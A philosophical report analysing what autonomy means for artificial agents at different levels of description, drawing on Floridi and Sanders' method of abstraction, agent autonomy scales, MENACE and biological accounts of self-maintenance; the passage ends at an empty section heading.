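# Autonomy at Different Levels of Description in Artificial Agents, and What It Requires Inside Them

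## Levels of description and the meanings of autonomy

An artificial agent is a program or machine that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. This broad definition covers game-playing programs, robots, and language-model agents, in which a language model runs in a loop with tools and memory until it finishes a task. Engineers and philosophers often call such systems autonomous, from the Greek for "self" and "law", meaning roughly that they govern themselves.

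The word "autonomy" becomes harder to apply once one looks inside an agent. An agent that books a journey can be described in several ways. As a whole, it compares trains, changes its plan when one sells out and pays for the ticket. As a program, it is a loop that sends text to a model and runs whatever commands come back. As a neural network, it is a long series of multiplications and additions, and as hardware, it is transistors switching. Self-government seems easy to find in the first description and hard to find in the last. Some writers conclude that autonomy exists only relative to a description. Others hold that an agent can govern itself as a whole only if something at a lower level also governs itself. Still others hold that a self-governing whole can arise from parts that govern nothing. Both "level" and "autonomy" have several meanings, so people can easily disagree about these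 views while talking about different things.

### Observables, levels and states

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, define a level of description exactly. They start from a typed variable, a name together with the set of values it may take. The variable becomes an *observable* once somebody states which feature of the system it stands for. Two colleagues may both record people's height with a rational-valued variable h, one in feet and the other in metres. They share a variable but have different observables. A *level of abstraction* is then a finite, non-empty set of observables.

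One level is lower, or more concrete, than another when it includes the other's observables and adds more. A lower level can also describe the same feature in finer detail. Floridi and Sanders describe a traffic light first by its colour, with the values red, amber and green, and then by the wavelength of its light, which can be any positive number. Each colour c corresponds to a band of wavelengths, λ_c ≤ wavelength ≤ λ_c′, so anyone who knows the wavelength can work out the colour, but not the reverse. Floridi and Sanders also require that, when two levels are linked, the lower description rule out every combination of values that the higher one rules out.

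A plug-in lamp with a timer shows how this works for a system that changes. The lamp comes on at 18:00 and goes off at 23:00. Suppose someone checks it once an hour and records only whether it is lit. This *light level* has one observable and two states, on and off. The *clock level* adds the hour on the timer's dial, from 0 to 23. This gives 2 × 24 = 48 possible combinations, but only 24 occur, five with the light on and nineteen with it off. Removing the hour from any of these 24 combinations gives a state at the light level.

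A description of change needs both states and the transitions between them. At the clock level, the *transition rule* is that the hour h goes to h + 1 (and 23 goes to 0), and the light is on if the new hour is at least 18 and less than 23. Each state has exactly one successor. At the light level, "off" is sometimes followed by "off" and sometimes by "on", and the current state doesn't determine which. The lamp looks random because this level omits the hour, which determines whether the light is on. Floridi and Sanders make the same point with a game of chess seen only along the files, the columns that run from player to player. To a spectator with this view, whether a move captures a piece appears to be a matter of chance.

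### Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

At a given level of description, a transition is *external* if it takes input or gives output, and *internal* if it does neither. A system is *interactive* if it and its environment can act on each other. It is *autonomous* if it has internal transitions, meaning that it can change state without directly responding to its environment. It is *adaptable* if its interactions can change its transition rules. Floridi and Sanders define an agent as a system with all three properties, always at a stated level.

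At the light level, the lamp is autonomous and nothing more. (The glow counts here as the lamp's state, not as output to the room.) The same is true at the clock level, since the clock is part of the lamp. But many cheap timers have no independent clock. They use a small motor that turns in step with the alternating current from the wall socket, which runs at fifty cycles a second in Europe. If each cycle counts as an input, every advance of the dial is a response to the environment, and at this *mains level* the lamp is not autonomous. A lamp with a battery and a quartz crystal would still be autonomous when described in the same detail, although someone who checked only the light and the dial every hour could not tell the two lamps apart.

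A push button makes the lamp interactive, with presses as input and light as output. The lamp becomes adaptable if it also stores its switch-on hour and moves it one hour earlier whenever somebody turns the lamp on by hand before the timer does. An observer who records presses and light, but not the stored hour, will find that the rule has changed, because the lamp came on at 18:00 last week and at 17:00 this week. If the observer also records the stored hour, that hour becomes part of the state and the rule stays the same. Floridi and Sanders reach the same conclusion about machine-learning software, which they consider adaptable for a user without access to the code but not for someone who can read it.

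Engineers use "adaptation" more loosely. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, points out that a system can adapt to an uncertain environment without learning model parameters during operation. A robot that steers round a fallen chair is interactive because it changes state in response to input. But it may have followed the same rules as before, so steering round the chair does not show that it is adaptable.

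Autonomy as internal transition is a weak property. A swinging pendulum has it if the description leaves out gravity and air resistance, as Floridi and Sanders accept. They add that including air resistance makes the pendulum adaptive, and that then including its whistling sound makes it interactive. That order works only because their wording lets anything change the transition rules. If only interactions can change them, as in the definition above, a pendulum cannot adapt before it interacts. Still, one can check for this weak property by listing the observables and transitions and seeing whether any transition happens without input or output. Few people who call an AI agent autonomous have such a list in mind, however.

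### Working without supervision

"Autonomous" now most commonly describes a system that works without a human in charge of each step. Scales for this kind of autonomy are older than modern AI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely to the levels of driving automation that carmakers and regulators use. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) distinguish scales for AI agents by what they grade. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade the range of tasks the agent performs unaided; Morris and colleagues grade the agent's role, from tool to consultant to fully autonomous AI; and Feng and colleagues grade the role left to the user.

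That user-centred scale comes from the 2025 essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without the user's involvement. Its running example is a request for a research report, with the same model and tools at all five levels.

| Level | User's role | Who does the work | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans; the agent suggests searches and summarises on request | Decide every step |
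| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and divide the tasks | Edit the agent's work or take it over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks for expertise and preferences | Pause the agent, comment, request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Supply a password, approve or refuse |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything | Read the logs, switch it off |

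The essay distinguishes autonomy from capability, which is how well an agent does on tests, and from agency, which is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can call only a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching has little agency and a lot of autonomy. However, the test the essay proposes partly conflates autonomy with capability. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds user involvement step by step until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The amount of involvement it needed determines its autonomy level. An incompetent agent designed to run without a user would fail the unaided round and be assigned a low level because of its incompetence, despite its design.

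Autonomy in this sense is a property of the arrangement between a system and people, so it can change while the system stays the same. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) treats it as a setting of the harness, the software around the language model, which operators can adjust for each task and tool. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) placed 30 deployed agents on the five-role scale. They found that a product's ordinary chat could be at level 1 while its "deep research" function was at levels 3 to 5. They use "autonomy" to mean only automation without a human in the loop, not independent volition.

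Usage data support the same conclusion. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the longest stretches of uninterrupted work by the coding agent Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, whereas better models alone should have produced jumps. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Part of the growth therefore came from people giving the agent more latitude. *Physical AI* describes autonomy as the degree to which people delegate action selection and adaptation to a system within a specified operating range, so even the most autonomous system has limits on its latitude.

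None of this measures internal transitions. An agent that stops for approval before every command still passes through many states between stops. The timer lamp needs no user from week to week, so it would score very high if the scale applied to lamps.

### Having one's own goals, and keeping oneself in being

A more demanding tradition defines autonomy by where an agent's goals come from. In *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe define autonomous agents as those that generate their own goals from motivations. A motivation is a standing preference, such as hunger or curiosity, that does not itself specify a state of affairs to bring about. Greed, for example, is a motivation that may produce the goal of robbing a bank. In their framework, something is an agent because it serves a goal, and agents can pass goals to one another. They argue that some agents must generate their own goals, because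 goals would have no origin if every agent took its goals from another. The chain of goals runs from agent to agent, not down through levels of description. Autonomy in this sense is all or nothing. An agent that needs help to reach its goal is no less autonomous, although Luck and colleagues accept independence from others, which comes in degrees, as a practical stand-in.

The definition by Luck and colleagues does not specify how an agent acquired its motivations, so a designer may have installed them. Consider a robot in which a falling battery charge produces the goal of finding a socket. To an observer who records only the robot's goals, they seem to appear without a cause. The observer must also record the charge to see the rule that produces them. The robot is autonomous by this definition whether or not the charge is recorded, because the source of the goal is inside the robot.

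Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, would require more than an installed drive for full autonomy. Wheeler contrasts AI that has its own goals with systems, such as self-driving cars, that are autonomous only in the milder sense that people cede control to them. For the richer kind, Wheeler starts from three features proposed by the philosopher Margaret Boden: experience shapes the agent's inner mechanisms, those mechanisms arise by self-organisation rather than outside design, and the agent can reflect on them and modify them. All three come in degrees. Wheeler thinks they are still not enough, because a fully autonomous agent would also have to arrive at a life-plan and revise it in response to evidence.

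In theoretical biology, autonomy means that a system produces and maintains itself. In Wheeler's summary of Francisco Varela's account, such a system is a network of interdependent processes whose activity keeps producing the boundary that makes it one thing, a condition known as organisational closure. *Differences between Industrial Models of Autonomy and Systemic Models of Autonomy* (Lodwich, 2016), an openly opinionated essay, drops the closed boundary and requires only the ability to maintain a structure in a changing environment. By this definition a rock is autonomous, because its atoms hold one another in place, but a circle of stones on a table is not. Vacuum cleaners also qualify if their users count as part of the system, since people keep making more of them. That seems too generous, but it shows how little this meaning has to do with supervision. For example, a coding agent that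 works unsupervised for an hour ordinarily does nothing to maintain the servers it runs on.

In this report, "autonomy" without qualification means the ability to make internal transitions. This is the weakest of these senses and the only one whose definition refers to a level of abstraction.

### Three things called levels

The five "levels" of supervision are grades on a scale, not levels of description. Apart from this use, "level" refers to three different relations.

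One sense of "lower level" is finer description. The clock level is below the light level in this sense because a description that includes the hour on the dial contains more detail, not because the hour is physically smaller than the light.

Levels can also relate a whole to its smaller parts, such as a flock to its birds. Floridi and Sanders call these levels of organisation. They doubt that nature has such levels independently of how we describe it, but note that a machine's specifications may determine its levels. A description can cover the parts of a whole without describing each part in detail. For example, a record of every bird's position covers the parts of the flock but leaves out everything inside each bird.

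The layers of a computing stack are another kind of level. A Python program usually runs on an interpreter, a separate program that reads and carries out its instructions. The interpreter in turn runs as machine instructions, which the processor's circuits execute. Each layer determines what the layers above it can express. The interpreter lies below the Python program, but it is not a collection of smaller Python programs or smaller agents. The Python program's parts are its functions and modules, and a quite different interpreter could run them with the same results. So a claim that an autonomous program must have autonomy "below" it could be about its modules, its interpreter or a more detailed record of its run, and evidence about one of these may be worthless for the others.

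Tan (2026), in *Defining AI-Native Systems*, divides a built system's decisions, rather than its machinery, into layers. The design fixes which implementations are possible, the implementation fixes which policies are possible, and the policy fixes each action at run time. Tan then distinguishes who executes a decision from who may change how the system makes it. A learned program that picks which items to drop from a cache executes thousands of decisions, but it cannot retune its own weights or rewrite its own code, so Tan denies that it is autonomous. Tan concedes that the boundary between policy and implementation is conventional, since a threshold counts as policy in a settings file but as implementation when it is written into the compiled program. Adaptability has the same problem, because changing the threshold changes the system's state if the threshold counts as data, but changes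 its rules if it counts as code.

### Autonomy at a level and autonomy of a level

So far, autonomy has been a property of a system at some level of description. Philosophers of science also speak of the autonomy *of* a level, meaning that scientists can study the higher level without considering the lower one. Floridi and Sanders quote a standard kind of example from the vision scientist David Marr. The temperature, pressure and density of gas in a bottle follow their own laws, which scientists can use without writing an equation for each particle. They need only show that the two descriptions are consistent in principle.

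Either kind of autonomy can occur without the other. The gas laws work very well without describing the particles, but gas that has settled in a sealed bottle makes no internal transitions at the level of temperature and pressure, which stay the same until something heats or squeezes it. The timer lamp is the opposite case. Described only as on or off, it changes by itself, but someone who knew only that it was off now could not say whether it would be on in an hour without consulting the dial. An argument from "psychology can ignore neurons" to "minds govern themselves" therefore needs a further premise, as does an argument in the other direction.

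### The downward requirement in three strengths

The *downward requirement* is the claim that a system which is autonomous at a high level must also be autonomous lower down. It comes in three strengths:

- The system must be autonomous at every lower level.
- It must be autonomous at the next level down.
- It must be autonomous at some lower level or other.

The mains-driven lamp shows how the three versions differ. It is autonomous at the light level and at the clock level below it, but not at the mains level below that. If we start from the light level, the "next level" and "some level" versions are true of the lamp, and the "every level" version is false. If we start from the clock level, all three are false.

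Someone who proposes the requirement may mean it to apply only to one special level, such as that of the whole agent, or to every level except the bottom one. On the second reading, the "next level" version becomes equivalent to the "every level" version, because each autonomous level requires another just beneath it, all the way down. The "some level" version still allows gaps, but if the series has a lowest level, that level must be autonomous too. Otherwise the lowest autonomous level would need another autonomous level beneath it, and there would be none. In all three versions, then, an agent that is autonomous at any level must also be autonomous in its most basic description, which for a computer might be its circuits. If there is no most basic description, because one can always add another observable, each autonomous level requires a lower one without end.

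"Next" also only makes sense within a series. Engineers have settled which layer comes next in a computing stack, but whoever lists the levels of abstraction chooses which level comes next. If a level adds two observables at once, there is always room before it for a level that adds only one of them.

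## The view that autonomy depends on the level at which a system is observed

On the relative view, nobody can say whether a system is autonomous without first specifying which observables they are using. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, reach this view by considering how terms are defined. They argue that some terms seem to have one correct definition only because everybody already shares a viewpoint. People have no such shared viewpoint for "agent", so they can't settle its definition until they choose one. Floridi and Sanders take Alan Turing's treatment of machine intelligence as their model. Turing proposed a test for intelligence in a particular setting, a conversation through a computer interface, instead of defining intelligence in general.

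### A machine made of matchboxes

Their most detailed example is MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, which Donald Michie described in 1961. MENACE plays noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) as O and moves first. It has a matchbox for each of the about 300 positions in which O may have to move, counting symmetrical positions as one. Each box contains coloured beads, with one colour for each legal move. To make a move, the operator finds the box for the current position, draws a bead at random and plays the move of that colour. O makes at most five moves in a game, so a game uses at most five boxes. If MENACE loses, the operator leaves out the beads drawn during the game. After a draw, the operator returns each bead to its box with one more of the same colour, and after a win with three more.

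Suppose the box for the empty board starts with four beads for each of the three distinct openings (corner, edge and centre). The chance of a corner opening is then 4/12, or 33%. If MENACE opens in the corner and loses, the chance drops to 3/11, or 27%. A draw would have raised it to 5/13 (38%) and a win to 7/15 (47%). Over many games the beads for bad moves run out until, according to Floridi and Sanders, MENACE can no longer pick a bead that produces a losing move.

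They then describe MENACE at three levels, each of which includes the one before it.

| Level | What the observer records | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single game | The board at each turn and the result | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tournament | The same for a long series of games | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System | The games, the beads in every box and the operating rules | Yes | Yes | No |

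In a single game, an observer sees MENACE respond to its opponent but cannot tell whether its way of choosing moves ever changes. Over a tournament, the observer sees its results improve and can use ordinary statistics to show that the rule has changed. An observer who can see inside the boxes finds that MENACE follows the same rule throughout, drawing a bead from the right box and adjusting the boxes when the game ends. Only the numbers of beads change, and at this level they are part of the state. Since Floridi and Sanders require an agent to have all three properties, MENACE is an agent only at the tournament level.

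The first two entries for autonomy require a charitable reading. Every change on the board is either a move by X, which is input, or a move by O, which is output, so strictly speaking no transition is internal. Floridi and Sanders note that the choice of move looks random at the single-game level, but a random response to input is still a response. The opening move is a better candidate because MENACE makes it without any stimulus, although it is still output. The case is clearest when the observer can see inside the boxes, because drawing a bead and adjusting the boxes neither take input nor give output, provided that the operator's hands count as part of MENACE.

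### Two cases in which autonomy disappears

An observer who looks inside MENACE's boxes no longer finds it adaptable, but still finds it autonomous. Floridi and Sanders also give examples in which autonomy disappears. One is a hospital thermostat that takes in the temperature and data on patients' well-being and controls a heater. An observer who records these inputs, the device's state and its output will find it interactive, but neither autonomous nor adaptable. If the device changes colour when its surroundings change, and the observer records only the colour, the colour seems to change by itself, so the thermostat is autonomous at this level. When the observer also records the changes in the surroundings as inputs, the thermostat is interactive again and no longer autonomous.

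The other example is SmartPaint, a coating that looks like ordinary paint but changes its electrical properties when the structure underneath vibrates in ways that may cause fractures. Engineers can measure the change to see where repairs are needed. To an observer who records only the electrical properties, the paint is autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptable. If the observer also records data on the structure, Floridi and Sanders count the paint as an agent. If the observer then adds a model of how the paint works, the model shows that each electrical change follows directly from the input, and they no longer count the paint as an agent.

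These examples are inconsistent about when autonomy is lost. The thermostat loses it as soon as the observer records the cause of the change, but the paint loses it only when the observer also acquires a model. A model may be just a law that connects two observables, without adding a third. If learning that law were enough to end the paint's autonomy, autonomy would depend on what the observer understands as well as on what the observer records. It seems better to define the transition rule at a level as whatever pattern in fact connects the recorded variables, whether or not anyone has worked it out. The paint then stops being autonomous as soon as the observer records the vibrations.

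Bryson (2026), in *Limits of Autonomy*, reports pilot results in which making a robot's workings transparent helped people understand it and made it seem less autonomous. They also had a stronger sense of human control, and the effect did not vary with how humanlike they thought the robot was. A pilot study of impressions cannot establish what autonomy is, but this result is what we would expect if people attribute autonomy when they cannot see what causes a change.

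### A system with two variables

A small system illustrates the general point. A device has a state x, either 0 or 1, and receives an outside signal e, which is 1 when a pulse arrives and 0 otherwise. At each clock tick, its new state is x′ = f(x, e), where f is a fixed rule. The high level H records only x. The low level L records both x and e, with e as input.

Suppose that f flips x when a pulse arrives and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If x starts at 0 and the signal over five ticks is 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, then x takes the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. An observer at H sees three changes and no input, so at H all three are internal transitions and the device is autonomous. An observer at L sees that every change coincides with a pulse, so at L all three are external transitions and the device is not autonomous.

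More generally, if every combination of x and e can occur:

- The device is autonomous at H if f(x, e) ≠ x for some x and some e.
- The device is autonomous at L if f(x, 0) ≠ x for some x.

In this set-up, a device that is autonomous at the lower level, L, is also autonomous at the higher level, H, but the reverse need not hold. If a device can change without a pulse, someone who ignores pulses will also see it change. Leaving out an input can therefore make a device autonomous at H, but it cannot remove autonomy that the device has at L.

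Recording a new variable can take away a device's autonomy if the variable is an input, but not if it is part of the device's state. Suppose a third level records x together with a counter that advances by one at every tick. The counter's steps are internal transitions, so the device is autonomous at this level even if x never changes. Because the counter is not an input, recording it cannot turn an internal change of x into an external one. MENACE likewise stays autonomous when its boxes are open, because the beads are part of its state. The thermostat loses its autonomy when its surroundings are recorded, because the conditions in a ward are inputs to it. Exposing hidden state can still end adaptability, as it does for MENACE.

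Like the mains-driven lamp, the pulse-driven device is a counterexample to the "every level" version of the downward requirement and, if L is the next level down, to the "next level" version. The "some level" version is harder to refute. It fails if L is the lowest level in the series. But at a still more detailed level, the device might store each pulse briefly before flipping x. The flip itself would then take no input, and the device would be autonomous again. Real circuits have such delays, so autonomy as internal transition can disappear at one level and return at a finer one.

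### Whether everything is an agent at some level

The first condition above also makes this kind of autonomy easy to achieve, because anything that changes at all is autonomous at a level that leaves out the causes of its changes. Critics can then object that, on the relative view, anything is an agent at some level. Floridi and Sanders deny this, holding that most things are not agents at any level. They say it would be absurd to consider the moral accountability of a magnetic strip that holds a knife to a kitchen wall.

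Even the knife strip meets all three conditions for an agent at one level of observation. Suppose an observer records only which knives people put on the strip and whether they stay there. The strip is interactive because it takes knives and holds them. Each knife leaves a little grease, so a heavy knife that stayed up last month slides off today. The observer does not record the grease, so at this level the strip's interactions have changed its transition rule, which makes it adaptable. One night a passing lorry shakes the wall and a knife falls. The observer does not record the lorry either, so at this level the strip changed state without input, which makes it autonomous. Nobody would choose this level for any serious purpose, but the definition of an agent does not exclude it.

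If autonomy depends on the level at which a system is observed, there must be a way to judge some levels better than others. *The Method of Levels of Abstraction* (Floridi, 2008) provides one, which it describes as pluralism without relativism. Levels can be compared by how well they fit with one another, how fully they use the available data and how far they meet the demands of explanation and prediction. These demands depend on the observer's purpose. The right observables include colour and acidity for judging a wine, and supplier and price for ordering it.

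This reply does rule out the knife strip as an agent. A level that includes grease and vibrations predicts falling knives better, and a shopkeeper who sells such strips has no need to describe them as agents. But the same standard counts against the examples that Floridi and Sanders want to keep. In the two-variable system, suppose that pulses arrive at random on half of the ticks. An observer at H can predict the next state correctly only half of the time, while an observer at L, who records each pulse as it arrives, is right every time. An extra observable cannot make the best available prediction worse, because the observer can always ignore it. So a ranking by predictive success alone favours lower levels, where inputs are recorded and apparent changes of rule turn out to be changes of state. MENACE would no longer count as an agent either, since the beads give the exact chance of each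 move and the tournament results give only an estimate.

A higher level can be preferable because the lower one takes more effort to use. A child playing against MENACE gains little from a list of the beads in 300 boxes, but benefits from knowing that the machine loses less often than it did last week. The tournament level is better for the child's purpose, and at that level MENACE is adaptable. Someone repairing the machine, however, needs to know about the beads. Similarly, an engineer who writes a program that changes its own code, the case that *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) raises, has reasons to examine the code that a user lacks.

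So the ranking settles the matter only after someone has chosen a purpose, and people may have an interest in that choice. In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue that agency emerges from social interactions and can't be located in an individual. Whether something has agency can therefore vary with the observer and the social or legal context. They point to an incentive to persuade the public that AI models are agents, since blame may then fall on an opaque network instead of the company that built it. Describing the system at a level that hides the company's decisions would help shift the blame in this way.

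I think the reply still holds, but in a weaker form. Whether MENACE is adaptable at a given level is a fact anyone can check, and people can argue sensibly about which level serves a given purpose. But no ranking determines which purpose to choose, and someone who hides the relevant causes to escape blame makes no logical error. Jan van Leeuwen, in *On Floridi's Method of Levels of Abstraction* (2014), asks how anyone should specify a level in the first place, and suggests annotating levels with the perspective from which to take them, which would at least make the choice of purpose public.

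### Whether a new description can change what a thing is

Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, discuss an objection that they credit to Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*. The objection is that morality already belongs to a particular level, with its own concepts and standards, so calling a machine a moral agent because it meets the conditions at a more abstract level assumes what was to be proved. This applies less directly to autonomy as internal transition, which has no established level of its own, than to richer senses of autonomy. If autonomy means acting for one's own reasons, then a level with no observables for reasons is the wrong level at which to assess it.

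Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri add a second objection, that Floridi moves from "this system is interactive, autonomous and adaptable at some level" to "this system really is a moral agent". They argue that describing a system differently does not change the system, so describing a self-driving car as a decision-maker does not give it a mind.

A defender of the relative view can agree that observing a system at a different level does not change it. When an inspector buys a vibration sensor, nothing happens to the paint. "Autonomous" is relative in the way "moving" is. A train passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the platform, and observing from the platform does not change the passenger. The objection succeeds only when somebody leaves out the level, as people easily do. "MENACE is an agent at the tournament level" is true under Floridi and Sanders's definition,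 but "MENACE is an agent" is unsupported unless it is shorthand for that claim.

Critics will still want to know what the system is like apart from any level. Floridi thinks this demand is a mistake like those behind Kant's antinomies, pairs of opposed claims that each seem reasonable, such as that the world has a beginning in time and that it has none. On his reading, both of these claims fail because they treat a feature of how we observe the world as a feature of the world itself. On the antinomy about freedom, by contrast, he thinks we may remain agnostic, because our models always describe events as caused, but that does not disprove freedom in the systems we model. This position is more modest than the relative view sometimes sounds. It implies that nobody can establish autonomy without choosing a level, but not that autonomy is only what we observe at some level.

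### Boundaries, goals and other choices

Another critic, Figà-Talamanca, accepts the three conditions in *From AI to Octopi and Back* but denies that they are enough for agency. The paper's example is an octopus's tentacle. About three-fifths of the animal's nervous system is in its tentacles. A severed tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours, and when an octopus fetches an object, the tentacle's own nerves determine where it bends. Figà-Talamanca argues that the tentacle is interactive, autonomous and adaptable but is not an agent, because its movements make sense only as part of what the whole octopus is doing, and that, by analogy, an AI system has agency only in relation to the people who use it or the wider system in which it works.

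Figà-Talamanca treats the three conditions as internal properties that make a system an agent, regardless of how anyone interprets it. This is hard to reconcile with MENACE, or with Floridi and Sanders's statement that each property makes sense only at a prescribed level. Floridi and Sanders could accept that the tentacle is an agent at one level, but the example still raises a difficulty about boundaries. The brain's commands to the tentacle are inputs if the brain is outside the system and internal transitions if it is inside, though the observables may be identical in both descriptions.

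In the two-variable system too, e is an input if the boundary encloses only the device, but part of the state if the boundary also encloses the source of the pulses. If the source sends its pulses unprompted, this larger system is autonomous at a level with the same two observables. Floridi and Sanders include the choice of inputs in the level, but treating it as a separate choice is clearer, because two people can agree on everything they record and still disagree about whether the system is autonomous.

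In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) write about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They start from four conditions for agency: the system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal and adapt its behaviour to that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a choice, and call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

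For the boundary, they cite Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, a learning program's boundary might include the whole neural network and the random-number generator, or only the last few layers, and the choice can change quantities such as the best policy. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables appear in a causal model. Some systems count as agents under one plausible set of variables but not under another. Of the four, this dependence on the choice of variables is the closest to the thermostat's loss of autonomy.

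The argument about adaptivity concerns a fixed policy, a rule that assigns an action to each input. If any change in output counts as adapting, the policy adapts when a different input leads to a different action, but if only a change in the rule counts, it never adapts. This report's definition of adaptability already settles which kind of change counts, but applying it still requires specifying the level at which the system is observed.

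Their argument about goals is weaker. Abel and colleagues point out that any system with outputs can be described as pursuing some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° might have the goal of doing so. In the mathematics of inferring goals from behaviour, a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. They conclude that whether a system is meaningfully pursuing a goal depends on an arbitrary choice of reference point. But these examples mainly show that behaviour does not settle which goal a system has, which is compatible with there being a fact about it. Someone could turn the broken thermostat's dial to 18° and see that nothing changes. This test distinguishes the broken thermostat from a working one without relying on the observer's preferences, though it leaves open what a goal is.

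Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a proof and a formal definition of a frame to later work. They also say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating something as having beliefs and desires when doing so is useful, and Abel and colleagues suggest that this could become a rule for choosing the frame with the most predictive or explanatory power. A rule based on prediction alone would have the same problem as Floridi's ranking, because the most predictive frame may be one in which no agent appears.

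### Agency without intelligence

Floridi has since applied the account to language models. *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (Floridi, 2023) treats them as agents that can act successfully without understanding anything. The Moritz College of Law's lecture announcement, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, states the thesis for AI in general, describing it as a radically new kind of agency in which systems solve problems and shape outcomes without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. Floridi proposes asking about AI's agency instead of debating whether it really thinks.

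The thesis that a language model acts without understanding continues the programme of 2004, which defined agents without reference to minds, but it also answers a question that the earlier method was designed to avoid. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders set mental states aside and present this as a way to bypass the question of whether artificial agents have them. On the relative view, an answer to that question needs its own level, with observables that would differ if the model did understand. A level that records only the text going in and coming out may be enough to show that the system acts effectively, but the claim that it does so without understanding would need further support.

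## The view that autonomy at a high level needs autonomy below it

On the relative view, an agent can be autonomous as a whole and a plain mechanism one level down, like the device that flips its state whenever a pulse arrives. Most people who have argued that autonomy at a high level needs autonomy below it were biologists and cyberneticians thinking about cells that build themselves, firms that stay in business and tissues that regrow, rather than such devices. They usually meant more by autonomy than an internal transition. They also differ over what is needed below. Some arguments require a whole that makes its own materials, others require parts that can act without orders from a centre, and others require parts with goals of their own.

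### Systems that make their own parts

The biological argument starts from *autopoiesis*, Greek for "self-making", a term that Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components. The components interact to regenerate the network, and they mark the system off as a unit in space. In a bacterium, enzymes make the material of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to continue working. Cummins (2014) notes in *Agency is Distinct from Autonomy* that Varela's more general notion of organisational closure is not tied to chemistry, so patterns of activity in a nervous system can qualify if they sustain one another.

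Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez (2008), in *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models*, build on this account but think it focuses too much on the system's interior. They distinguish *constitutive* processes, which produce the system, from *interactive* ones, which control its dealings with the environment. A cell, for example, pumps ions out through its membrane against their natural flow to keep water pressure from destroying it. This pumping is interactive, but it relies on a chain of reactions that the cell has already built, and without the pumping the cell would not last long enough to build anything else.

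On this account, an autonomous system acts to maintain itself, and it has a self to maintain only because its processes keep producing one another. Because these processes are physical, a description detailed enough to include the system's materials should show the system making and repairing them. Moreno and colleagues also draw on Stuart Kauffman's version of the argument, which concerns energy. Useful work requires constraints that channel the flow of energy, and building those constraints takes work. An autonomous system uses some of the work its constraints make possible to build more of them. A petrol engine does not, because its cylinders channel the energy of burning fuel into work but none of that work goes into building cylinders.

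The robot that looks for a socket when its battery runs low fails this test. Described only by its movements and charge, it looks after itself, but a description that includes its gears and wiring must also cover how they wear out, and nothing the robot does replaces them.

The constitutive argument, however, supports a downward requirement if "lower" means "more detailed", but not if it means "smaller". A cell's self-production becomes visible in a more detailed description of the same cell. The cell makes its enzymes, but none of them is autonomous, so the argument does not show that the parts must govern themselves.

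Moreno and colleagues think that the autonomy of a whole tends to increase as that of its parts decreases. When the ancestors of animal and plant cells took in other cells, the incorporated cells lost their autonomy. Cells in an animal's body keep their own metabolism, but the body heavily constrains their interactions. In an animal society, the members remain largely autonomous, and the society is a much simpler agent than they are. To explain why complex bodies need regulation from above, Moreno and colleagues cite Wayne Christensen. A pattern that spreads through local interactions takes longer to settle in a larger system. Such a process is also hard to make both reliable and able to reach many finely different states. Signals that act over longer distances help with both problems.

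Etxeberria and Umerez later joined *Outonomy*, a 2020–2023 research project led by Leonardo Bich and Xabier Barandiaran. The project's plan left open whether a new level of autonomy limits or expands the autonomy of its constituents, and it included democracies among the cases to study. A citizen may well be able to govern more of their own life inside a working state than outside one, so constituents need not always lose autonomy as cells do.

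The constitutive argument also implies that artificial autonomy is hard to achieve by design. Moreno and colleagues argue that if a strictly designed system's actions leave its identity unchanged, it does not make itself, but if they change its identity, it is no longer the direct result of the design. A builder would instead have to set up conditions in which the system could form itself.

In 2008 Moreno and colleagues judged that no artificial system was yet alive and that most models captured only half of autonomy. Robots modelled on animals interacted with their surroundings but did not construct themselves. Simulated chemical networks did, but they hardly interacted with their surroundings. Programs that evolved artificial agents usually selected them for one task chosen by the programmer, so an agent's behaviour did not affect whether it stayed intact. Many models also left out energy,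 although a real autonomous system needs a constant flow of it. Moreno and colleagues don't rule out artificial autonomy, and say that if somebody produced it, the fact that the system was alive would matter more than the fact that it was artificial. But they think such models should mainly be used to understand life.

Their dilemma shows that complete design and self-making are incompatible, but not that less design brings a system closer to self-making. For example, a program that learns may end up with rules that nobody wrote and still depend on people to build and repair the machine it runs on.

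### How much variety control takes

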